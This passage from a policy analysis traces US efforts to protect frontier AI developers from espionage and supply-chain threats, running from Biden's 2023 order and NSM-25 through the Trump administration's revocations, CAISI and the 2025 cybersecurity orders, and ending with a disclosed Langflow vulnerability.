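The reports might also have attracted spies. At a March 2024 hearing (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024), the Republican subcommittee chair, Nancy Mace, cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the order would create a target list for foreign adversaries. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account the year before. When asked whether the Commerce Department could keep the data from China, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance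 Institute said no, and Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings said yes.

The order required companies to describe how they protected the weights, but not to hand over the weights themselves, so Mace overstated the requirement when describing the reports as daily transfers of companies' "crown jewel secrets". A spy who stole the reports would learn where to look and what defenses to expect, but would still have to get past them. That is still valuable information to gather in one place, and BIS called it "extremely sensitive" when asking the public how to store it.

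### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War. Its Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, and Title III provides money to expand production. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the last expiry date as September 30, 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still directing DPA money to energy projects three weeks after that date.

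Twenty state attorneys general wrote to Raimondo in early 2024 that the DPA allows the government to promote production but not to regulate a new technology. Chilson made the same case in more detail at the March hearing. He argued that the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage for the DPA to remedy, and that reporting would only produce sensitive paperwork, not increase the supply of AI. He also said that Congress was considering 28 bills on AI, which the president had no right to preempt. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that none of the 28 had become law and that a president had to act when Congress did not, though inaction by Congress does not give a president new legal powers.

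The text of section 705 gave BIS a better answer. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance systems and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious". BIS and its predecessors had long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense, and surveyed the AI sector as early as 1994.

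The institute was less comfortable with open-ended reporting, since earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to collecting such data from companies in peacetime. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that Title VII was meant to play a marginal role, helping officials administer the act and find weak points in supply chains, and that it is a poor basis for governing frontier models.

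Much of Chilson's case fails because Section 705 does not require a survey to increase production. The survey does need a connection to the industries that support national defense, and questions about guarding weights have a fairly direct one because the military has good reason to avoid relying on a model that an adversary has copied or altered. Questions about whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons are harder to connect. The January 2024 survey therefore had a stronger legal basis than the permanent reporting system, and its security questions were among the easiest to defend. Trump's revocation ended the program before any court could rule on it.

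The precedent came up again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, wrote that Biden's order made it harder for the company to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all. But Hegseth was probably invoking Title I, which would force Anthropic to do business with the government, while Biden's order only required developers to answer questions.

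## The October 2024 memorandum's counterintelligence and supply-chain tasks

Executive Order 14110 made developers describe their defenses to the government. A year later, on October 24, 2024, the president gave the intelligence agencies work on the same problem. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), also called NSM-25, is addressed to twenty-six officials, including the directors of the FBI and the NSA. Its aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI, put advanced models to use in the security agencies, and shape international rules. It places no duties on companies. The day before its release, a senior official told reporters that the emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government" (White House, *Background Press Call*, 2024).

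Section 3.2, a short part of the nearly 40-page memorandum, covers protection from foreign spies. Its premise is that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own national security. In US intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" usually means a probability of at least 95 percent. Biden listed four techniques that competitors had used: research collaborations, investment schemes, insider threats and advanced hacking. The public text gives no examples and names no country, though CSIS interpreted most of the document as being about outcompeting China.

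CSIS argued that it made little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them cheaply. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum by researchers at a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel similarly wrote that frontier models take massive amounts of time, energy and capital to build but are easy to store, move and steal. Criminals can be a threat as well as states. In 2022, according to CSIS, criminals broke into the chip designer Nvidia and took chip designs, source code and the login details of more than 71,000 employees.

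Section 3.2 contains general statements of policy and three instructions, which cover a review of intelligence priorities, a study of the supply chain, and foreign investment. Investment is the only one of the four techniques with its own instruction. None of the instructions deals specifically with insiders or research partners, and the section does not mention the FBI or the NSA.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden told agencies to bring foreign AI experts into the country quickly, with "all appropriate vetting". He also gave his national security adviser 90 days to convene agencies to discuss faster visas for people who work with sensitive technologies. One option was to narrow the criteria for extra security checks on those applicants. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS pointed out that the text left unclear whether ties to countries of concern would count in the vetting, and whether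 company employees would face the same checks as students. American AI companies depend heavily on immigrants, which is a good reason to admit them quickly. But if the government closely checks fewer applicants, employers will have to do more of the work of spotting insider threats.

### The review of intelligence priorities

Each president ranks the topics that matter most for intelligence collection, and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework turns that ranking into more detailed guidance for intelligence agencies. Biden gave National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the ranking and the framework. They were to recommend changes that would help agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to related industries, such as chip design and production.

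A higher ranking in the framework can bring a topic more money. Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's nominee for Director of National Intelligence, wrote that the director must ensure that the framework informs the two main intelligence budgets (the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Tulsi Gabbard* (2025)). With more money for a topic, an agency can assign more analysts and collectors to it, and they may notice, for example, that a foreign service has begun studying the staff of a particular chip company. If a review only produces recommendations, none of this happens until someone accepts them.

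Sam Howell of CNAS wrote that chip companies in particular needed attention because the Chinese state's strategic aims probably now drive most Chinese espionage against them. Commercial interests used to drive it, Howell wrote, but US export controls now keep China from buying the most advanced chips and machinery. Howell cited a marked increase in lawsuits over stolen designs and anecdotal reports from several large companies of unprecedented attempts at theft. But lawsuits and anecdotes cannot show who ordered a theft, and the espionage case against Linwei Ding later failed on a similar question.

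### Critical nodes in the supply chain

ODNI had 180 days to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security had to help, along with other intelligence agencies. ODNI was to keep the work up to date, and all these agencies were to take steps to reduce the risks.

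The memorandum does not define "critical node," which ordinarily means a point that many others depend on and that is hard to replace. The Taiwanese factories that make most advanced AI chips would qualify, and a plant that packages chips or a supplier of electrical equipment for data centers might too. When separately ordering an economic assessment of the AI industry, Biden mentioned chip design, manufacture and packaging, computing resources and electricity, which suggests how far he meant the supply chain to extend.

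Disruption and compromise of the supply chain require different remedies. A blockade of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of chips, and everyone would notice at once. The remedy is a second supplier or a stockpile. Compromise is harder to notice because the affected node keeps working. A foreign service might recruit a data center technician who can copy model weights, or tamper with a server before delivery, and the victim might not find out for years. The remedies for compromise are inspection and counterintelligence. The two sets of remedies can conflict because a second chip factory protects against a blockade but gives another group of employees access to the designs.

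Michael Depp of CNAS thought supply-chain security received comparatively little attention because so much of the chain runs through allied countries. Depp cited recent Israeli supply-chain attacks and fears that bad weather would stop production. ODNI's list did not have to include weather risks because the tasking is limited to foreign actors.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2024) told officers at the National Defense University that agencies would make sure chip supply chains were "secure and free from foreign interference". This sounded more decisive than Biden's instruction to the agencies, which was only to reduce risks "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". That wording gives them no new power over a factory in Taiwan or a private data center in Virginia, so they would have had to rely on persuasion, their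 own purchasing and existing laws.

### Critical technical artifacts and foreign investment

The third tasking depends on a new term, "critical technical artifacts". The memorandum defines these as pieces of information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would make it substantially cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use the model's capabilities. Under current methods of building AI, they include the weights of a trained model and, in some cases, training data and code. The definition allows for new kinds of artifact if those methods change.

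The definition depends on what the information would be worth to someone else, so it covers more than the weights singled out in the 2023 voluntary commitments. Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the wider focus. A developer's carefully selected training data could qualify even if the thief never saw the model. Read literally, the definition could also cover a very large collection of a model's answers, which a rival can gather for distillation, although section 3.2 does not mention the practice. A general-purpose chip design probably would not qualify, because it is not specific to any model. Most of what Ding stole from Google was of that general kind. The text does not quantify "substantially", so it is unclear whether code that cut the cost of a training run by a tenth would count.

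Biden told CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to these artifacts or to training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances and other proprietary insights into building powerful systems. These additions cover most of what the definition of the artifacts leaves out. The instruction has no deadline.

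Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy a controlling stake in a startup that writes training software for frontier developers. The committee would now have a clear reason to ask whether the fund could read the startup's code or learn how its customers train their models. If the answer worried the committee, it could negotiate conditions, such as keeping the fund's staff away from the code, or refer the deal to the president, who can block it.

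Biden's instruction only added to what the committee should consider when reviewing "covered transactions", the deals it could already review by law. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* described the instruction as "a regulatory mechanism to ban harmful transactions", but that mechanism already existed.

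The instruction also fits poorly with the problem Biden used to justify it. Section 3.2 introduces it with a warning about "gray-zone methods", such as technology transfer and data localization requirements. In *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) described these methods as tactics that do not trigger a clear legal response. For example, a country might let an American company sell there only if it shares technology with a local partner or stores its data on local servers. But a company that accepts such terms has not sold anyone a stake, so CFIUS would normally have nothing to review.

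### The promise to warn developers

The White House described the counterintelligence provisions in stronger terms than the memorandum's public text does. Its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), said the memorandum made intelligence collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they needed to keep their inventions secure. Sullivan repeated both claims in his speech that day, and Bloomberg Government reported them as part of the memorandum.

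Neither order appears in section 3.2. On priorities, Biden asked for a review and recommendations and did not assign a rank. On sharing information, the closest passages in the whole memorandum are these:

- **Section 3.2(a)** makes it government policy to assist organizations outside government "as necessary". It names no agency and has no deadline.
- **Section 3.2(b)(ii)** tells agencies to reduce supply-chain risks. They could do so by warning a company, but they could also choose other methods.
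- **Section 3.3(h)(ii)** tells the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA's AI Security Center to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known AI cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats.
- **Section 3.3(e)(iv)** makes the AI Safety Institute the main channel for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm the public. The subject is what the model can do, not who wants to steal it.
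- **Section 4.1(e)(iv)** tells the Defense Department and ODNI to seek regular contact with AI companies and investors. The purpose is for the government to learn about useful technology.

The duty to publish guidance is the only one of these tasks that clearly requires agencies to share information about threats. Published guidance is useful for common weaknesses, such as a flaw in widely used software, but not for a specific counterintelligence warning, because a foreign service would read it too. If the FBI learned that a foreign officer was befriending an engineer at one company, it would have to tell that company privately.

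The order might instead be in the classified annex. Biden described the annex as covering, among other things, adversaries' use of AI, which is different from theft. But the official on the White House call said more broadly that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". The public text also requires agencies to report on their taskings in the annex, so the annex must contain some. An order in the annex seems a likelier explanation than loose drafting, since both claims are specific and neither appears in the public text.

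Congress had already required something similar in the Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002, which directs the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a part of ODNI, to carry out and coordinate outreach that warns the private sector of threats. George Street, nominated to lead the center, cited this duty in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Questions for George Wesley Street* (2025). Street wrote that counterintelligence staff in the field saw the center as a "think tank" and that it lacked solid links to investigators. He also wrote that it needed more "releasable" material, meaning intelligence cleared for outsiders to see.

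Agencies could therefore warn an AI developer without authorization in the memorandum. To do so, they had to notice the threat, remove anything that would expose a source, and find someone at the company who could act on the remaining information. The public tasks in section 3.2 deal almost entirely with noticing the threat.

### Reactions in Washington

Think tanks that disagreed on other aspects of AI policy supported Section 3.2. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), which generally favors light regulation, highlighted that the section made protecting American AI a national priority. The R Street Institute, a free-market group, saw the supply-chain and investment tasks as a renewed commitment to protecting the country's technological edge. At CNAS, Egan gave a practical reason for involving the security agencies: commercial data centers take security seriously but are unlikely to hold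 off a sophisticated state without the agencies' help. CSIS likewise doubted that the AI industry as a whole was prepared.

Critics focused on the security agencies' own use of AI. Parrish and colleagues reported the American Civil Liberties Union's complaint that those agencies were being "left to police themselves". Experts who annotated the memorandum for DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) praised its emphasis on responsible use but found key terms too broad and the accountability measures inadequate.

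The memorandum's critics complained about accountability, and their complaint applies at least as well to section 3.2, though none of them seems to have had that section in mind. Biden required agencies to publish their rules for using AI as far as feasible, but he did not require them to publish anything about the intelligence review or the supply-chain list. Secrecy makes sense for a list of the supply chain's weakest points, but it left outsiders unable to check the agencies' work.

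Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned on October 25, 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, that any deadline after January 20, 2025 would depend on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton".

### What agencies delivered

Both of section 3.2's deadlines fell after Trump's inauguration. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days into his term, so Biden's NSC staff would have had to finish it early to meet the deadline. The deadlines remained binding because Trump did not replace the memorandum until June 2026.

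| Task | Responsible | Due | Delivery status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities and recommend changes | NSC staff and ODNI | January 22, 2025 | Unknown |
| Identify critical nodes and list ways to attack them | ODNI, with five departments and other intelligence agencies | April 22, 2025, then ongoing | Unknown |
| Reduce the risks to those nodes | The same agencies | No date | Unknown |
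| Consider foreign access to AI secrets in investment reviews | CFIUS | No date | Unknown |
| Report to the president on all taskings, including secret ones | Seven agencies and missions, including ODNI and the Defense Department | July 21, 2025, then yearly | Unknown |

The memorandum's own check on the work was a set of yearly reports. ODNI had to report for all the intelligence agencies and attach the NSA's account in full. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury did not have to file their own reports, although they include the FBI, CISA and the chair of CFIUS. The reports were to continue for at least five more years, but Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, a month before the second set was due.

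The early work that became public concerned testing and purchasing. On November 20, 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It included the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members would jointly develop new tests and assess what advanced models could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. ODNI also published guidance in late November on acquiring and using foundation models, according to the law firm Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*.

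The taskforce was set up and outlasted the administration that created it. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and the institute overseeing it had been renamed. It carries out the memorandum's testing instructions in section 3.3 and has no stated role in protecting developers from espionage. Neither the FBI nor ODNI was among its first members. The taskforce gave the NSA and CISA a regular place to work with the office that developers deal with most, which could help if either agency had a warning to pass on.

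Sullivan said that the new intelligence priority meant "more resources and more personnel", and asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements. Twenty-one months later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the intelligence agencies still needed to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", and blamed the years after the September 11 attacks, when counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI, testified at the same hearing that private companies were now among the main targets. The witnesses had left government and may not have known the current classified budgets, but their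 account suggests that there has been no large increase in staff since 2024.

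## What the new administration revoked, kept and replaced from January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on the first day of his new term, but left Biden's order on AI data centers in force until July 2025 and the October 2024 AI memorandum, NSM-25, until June 2026. In the meantime, agencies had little public guidance on which of Biden's instructions still mattered.

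### The two January orders

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), signed on January 20, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on subjects from climate policy to immigration. Order 14110 is one line in the list, and the opening statement of reasons does not mention AI. The list omits the data center order of January 14, probably deliberately, since it includes an order that Biden signed two days later.

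Trump also ordered the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. He directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values", and to recommend by March 6 which to rescind.

Three days later, Trump signed an order on AI alone. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) told the president's science adviser, AI adviser and national security adviser to review all actions taken under Order 14110 and identify any that might obstruct a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The order let agencies keep anything compatible with the new policy, although Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*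 (2026) described it as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. The order set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results.

The order set a deadline for revising two budget office memos on how civilian agencies buy and use AI. The office replaced both on April 3, ten days late. On Just Security's podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, Joshua Geltzer, former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, saw "a lot of continuity" in the new versions. For example, they still required testing before use. Neither memo applied to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which remained under NSM-25.

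### What a revoked order leaves behind

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already completed its 2024 survey of AI developers when Trump revoked Order 14110. Neither of Trump's January orders required BIS to discard the answers, so it could keep consulting them. But answers about how a company protects its model weights go out of date when the company moves to a new data center, and BIS was no longer under an order to ask again.

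The proposed rule on regular reporting had never taken effect. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* noted that the proposal rested on both Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act. The act was still law, so BIS could in theory have continued the rulemaking, but that was unlikely under a president who had just revoked the order. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the September 2024 proposal, with no final rule or withdrawal notice, so BIS seems to have abandoned the rule without announcing it.

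A finished regulation is harder to remove because formally rescinding it takes another rule. On January 15, 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed the first American export controls on model weights, along with a worldwide license requirement for certain advanced chips. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration announced on May 13, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS sent a rule rescinding it to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew that rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Fourteen months after publication, the Diffusion Rule had still not been formally repealed.

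Export controls on model weights would not have stopped a hacker, but prosecutors might have been able to use them against an insider who sent weights abroad, without having to prove that the insider intended to help a foreign government. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out those convictions because the evidence of such intent was too weak.

### NSM-25 after January 2025

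NSM-25 remained in effect after the order that had called for it was revoked. Under the general rule given by the Federation of American Scientists, which keeps a list of presidential security directives, agencies still had to carry it out until a president rescinded or superseded it.

Trump's Order 14148 of January 2025 put every Biden national security memorandum under review, including NSM-25. Order 14179, signed the same month, presumably covered NSM-25 too, because the memorandum was a product of Order 14110. FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work* reported that the White House did not respond when a reporter asked for its position on NSM-25 and the data center order. In April, Geltzer said that policy for the security agencies was still in "wait and see mode".

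Nobody has published the review's findings on NSM-25. The review's only visible result came on March 14, when Trump revoked eighteen more of Biden's actions. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* lists two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales, but not NSM-25. Either the national security adviser did not recommend rescinding it, or Trump did not act on the recommendation.

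Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, had predicted that the memorandum's sections on foreign threats would probably survive. Shaw counted more than 80 required tasks in the memorandum and thought that the intelligence review, the supply-chain study and the tougher investment screening all fit Trump's first-term policies. Shaw wrote that Biden's staff would probably finish the intelligence review before the inauguration, and that its recommendations could then help shape the new administration's priorities.

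Shaw also pointed out that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum without rescinding it. Such an instruction need not be public, so NSM-25 could have been formally binding while agencies ignored much of it.

There is some evidence that agencies kept following NSM-25. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. When the Commerce Department reorganized the institute in June 2025, it kept this role and described it in almost the same words. The TRAINS taskforce, through which the institute and security agencies test models together, also continued. But the new administration had its own reasons to keep both, so they are weak evidence that anyone still treated NSM-25 as binding. There is no public evidence on whether agencies kept carrying out the memorandum's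 counterintelligence and supply-chain tasks.

Trump finally rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence of NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced it. The guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI in the security agencies and restricted others. This repeal was simpler than the repeal of Order 14110, which officials had to follow with a search for leftover policies.

### Security conditions for data centers on federal land

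The data center order, number 14141, offered developers a chance to lease federal land. Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to identify at least three sites each, if possible, for data centers able to train the most advanced models. In Order 14110, Biden had only made companies describe their security. A landlord can also set conditions, and the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) called for several:

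- Bidders had to submit a security plan, including rules on access for staff and materials. The departments had to consider proposed security measures when choosing winners.
- Leaseholders had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that protected everything at the site, including model weights. The Commerce Department would select the standards after consulting the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence.
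- Data center operators had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help assess the national security risks of models at the site.
- Companies had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there. They also had to limit the involvement of any investor or other person whom the Defense or Energy secretary considered a security concern.

The Defense Department also had one year to issue regulations protecting computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose essentially the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

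A developer that did not meet the security standards would have breached its lease. The condition on investors was broader than CFIUS screening, which can examine only certain kinds of deals. But the conditions applied only on federal land, so a developer could avoid them by building elsewhere. The departments could also leave out terms they thought did not serve national defense or the public interest.

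Biden's schedule called for bidding to open by March 31, 2025, and for winners to be chosen by June 30. In early April, the Energy Department published a request for information about 16 possible sites. Geltzer noted that the request kept the idea of using federal land but dropped Biden's insistence on clean energy. On July 23, Trump revoked Order 14141 in an order on data center permits, according to notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code. The revocation cancelled the hardware regulations six months before they were due. There is no public sign that any company leased a site on Biden's terms.

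### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute kept its staff, its place in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its tasks under NSM-25 after Order 14110 was revoked. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the center inside NIST and confirmed it as the industry's main government contact for testing.

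Under its new mission, CAISI would prioritize "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign AI systems and look for backdoors, or hidden ways of controlling them. Another new job was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*. Lutnick did not cancel those agreements in his statement, and he told CAISI to establish voluntary agreements with developers. He described the center as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Working with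 its predecessor was also voluntary, since the institute could not force a company to hand over a model.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The list of tasks supports the view that day-to-day testing continued but the purpose of the work changed.

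Protecting developers from spies was at most a small part of CAISI's job under either name. Its guidelines on securing AI systems could help a company defend its model weights, but most of the center's security work concerned what models can do and whether foreign ones are safe to use.

### The fate of each directive

| Inherited directive or office | Fate | Date | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-33 on research security (January 2021) | Kept | Not applicable | None needed |
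| Order 14110 on AI (October 2023) | Revoked | January 20, 2025 | Order 14148 |
| BIS survey of developers (January 2024) | Already complete; no public sign of a repeat | Not applicable | None |
| Proposed rule on regular reports (September 2024) | Apparently abandoned | No notice | None |
| Budget office memos on agencies' use and purchase of AI (2024) | Replaced | April 3, 2025 | Two new memos required by Order 14179 |
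| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Not enforced; repeal unfinished in March 2026 | May 13, 2025 | BIS announcement |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed, with a revised mission | June 3, 2025 | Commerce Department statement |
| Cybersecurity order (January 2025) | Amended | June 2025 | New executive order |
| Order 14141 on AI data centers (January 2025) | Revoked | July 23, 2025 | Order 14318 |
| TRAINS taskforce (November 2024) | Kept | Active in May 2026 | None needed |
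| NSM-25 and its guidance (October 2024) | Rescinded and replaced | June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 |

### Reasons and replies

Trump's main complaint was that Biden's rules slowed companies down. In Order 14179, he called them "barriers to American AI innovation" and said AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". FedScoop reported that Senator Ted Cruz had called the Biden administration's safety standards "woke". In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump described Order 14110 as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

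That description does not fit the order's reporting requirements well. BIS estimated that the reports would be a small burden on developers, and the order set no minimum standard of security. Opponents had better arguments, about the limits of the Defense Production Act and the danger of collecting sensitive reports in one place, but Trump's January orders included neither.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) made a somewhat different case against NSM-25, saying that the memorandum had burdened the security agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. Dependence was a real concern by then because Anthropic's Claude had been the first commercial language model cleared for classified networks, and the Pentagon was in a legal fight with the company. But Biden's Order 14141, which cited NSM-25 repeatedly, had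 told agencies to avoid getting locked in to one vendor where feasible.

Privacy advocates objected most to the loss of the framework that came with NSM-25. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the replacement offered no comparable protection for fundamental rights. Two former Pentagon officials were less alarmed. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Joint AI Center, did not see "a dramatic break", and Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw more continuity than change, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

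Neither side said much about foreign spies. The administration did not argue against asking developers how they protected their weights, or against requiring good security on federal land. Those measures disappeared because they were in orders that Trump opposed for other reasons. Shaw had similarly warned that the new administration might repeal all of NSM-25 because that was easier than removing the parts it disliked.

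## The cybersecurity orders of January and June 2025

Trump removed only parts of Biden's last cybersecurity order. Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. It covered government networks, the software agencies buy, encryption, digital identity and AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Trump did not revoke it on January 20 probably because Biden and the first Trump administration had agreed on much of cybersecurity policy.

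On June 6, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). It amends individual clauses of Biden's January order and leaves the rest in force. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the description of the threat barely changed, with China still listed as the most active and persistent attacker. Neither version of the AI section mentions model weights or directs any agency to warn developers about spies.

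### The AI tasks before and after

The AI section of Biden's order was meant to promote the use of AI in defending computer systems and to make AI systems more secure. It contained five instructions. The table splits the one on datasets in two because Trump kept only half of it.

| Task | Responsible | Biden's deadline | Trump's change | Delivery status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI as a defense for energy infrastructure | Energy Department, with the Defense and Homeland Security departments | 180 days after a Pentagon AI contest ended | Struck | Cancelled |
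| Start a program using advanced AI models for cyber defense | Defense Department | October 13, 2025 | Struck | Cancelled |
| Give priority to funding new datasets for cyber defense research | NIST, NSF, Energy and Homeland Security departments | June 15, 2025 | Struck | Cancelled |
| Open existing datasets to academic researchers | The same four | June 15, 2025 | Kept, due November 1, 2025 | Unknown |
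| Give priority to research on AI and security | The same four | June 15, 2025 | Struck | Cancelled |
| Handle flaws and break-ins in AI software through existing processes | Defense and Homeland Security departments, ODNI | June 15, 2025 | Kept, due November 1, 2025 | Unknown |

The research task would have been the most useful to a frontier developer. Two of its four topics were methods for designing secure AI systems and ways to prevent and recover from attacks on them. The other two were the security of AI coding assistants and ways for AI to help human analysts. Trump struck the task in June 2025, nine days before it was due. Agencies can still fund all of this work, but Order 14144 no longer requires them to prioritize it.

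The surviving requirement to share datasets could help a university team that needs records of past attacks to train a detection program. Agencies must share such data "to the maximum extent feasible", while considering business confidentiality and national security. Neither president listed the datasets or asked for a report, so an agency could release nothing and claim that sharing was not feasible.

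The June order kept two AI tasks, and the one that matters more for the security of AI systems went to the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and ODNI. By November 1, they had to include AI software in their existing processes for learning about software flaws, deciding which were urgent, fixing them and tracking break-ins. They also had to share indicators of compromise for AI systems, which are traces of a break-in, such as the internet address of an attacker's server. This task is missing from the description in CyberScoop's *Trump cyber executive order takes aim at prior orders, secure software, identity*, which presented the new AI policy as mainly about the other task, academic access to data.

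Biden had told the three agencies to coordinate this work with the White House budget office. Trump added the science policy office and the National Cyber Director to that coordination. No agency appears to have announced finishing the task, and Trump did not require them to.

Both presidents exempted national security systems, which include the computers that handle classified information. The Defense Department and ODNI therefore must carry out the task only on their less sensitive networks. Biden separately gave the Defense Department 90 days to draft comparable requirements for the exempt systems, and Trump kept that clause.

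### One flaw in an AI tool

Langflow is a popular open-source program for building AI agents. Its users connect language models to databases and other services by dragging and dropping components, and the program can store the passwords and access keys that these connections need.

On July 29, 2025, researchers at Obsidian Security told Langflow's developers about a serious flaw. If a logged-in user opened a malicious web page, an attacker could take over the account, run code on the server and read the stored keys. *CVE-2025-34291*, the researchers' account, describes a first fix that had no effect. In late September, Langflow released a version that let users protect themselves by changing the settings, but the defaults remained unsafe. The developers had taken nearly two years to fix an earlier flaw, and had abandoned one attempt because it would have broken existing features.

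In October, Obsidian asked VulnCheck, a company that can register software flaws, to give this one a CVE number. CVE numbers let software makers, users and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. Obsidian published its findings on December 5. Langflow released a security update that month, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026).

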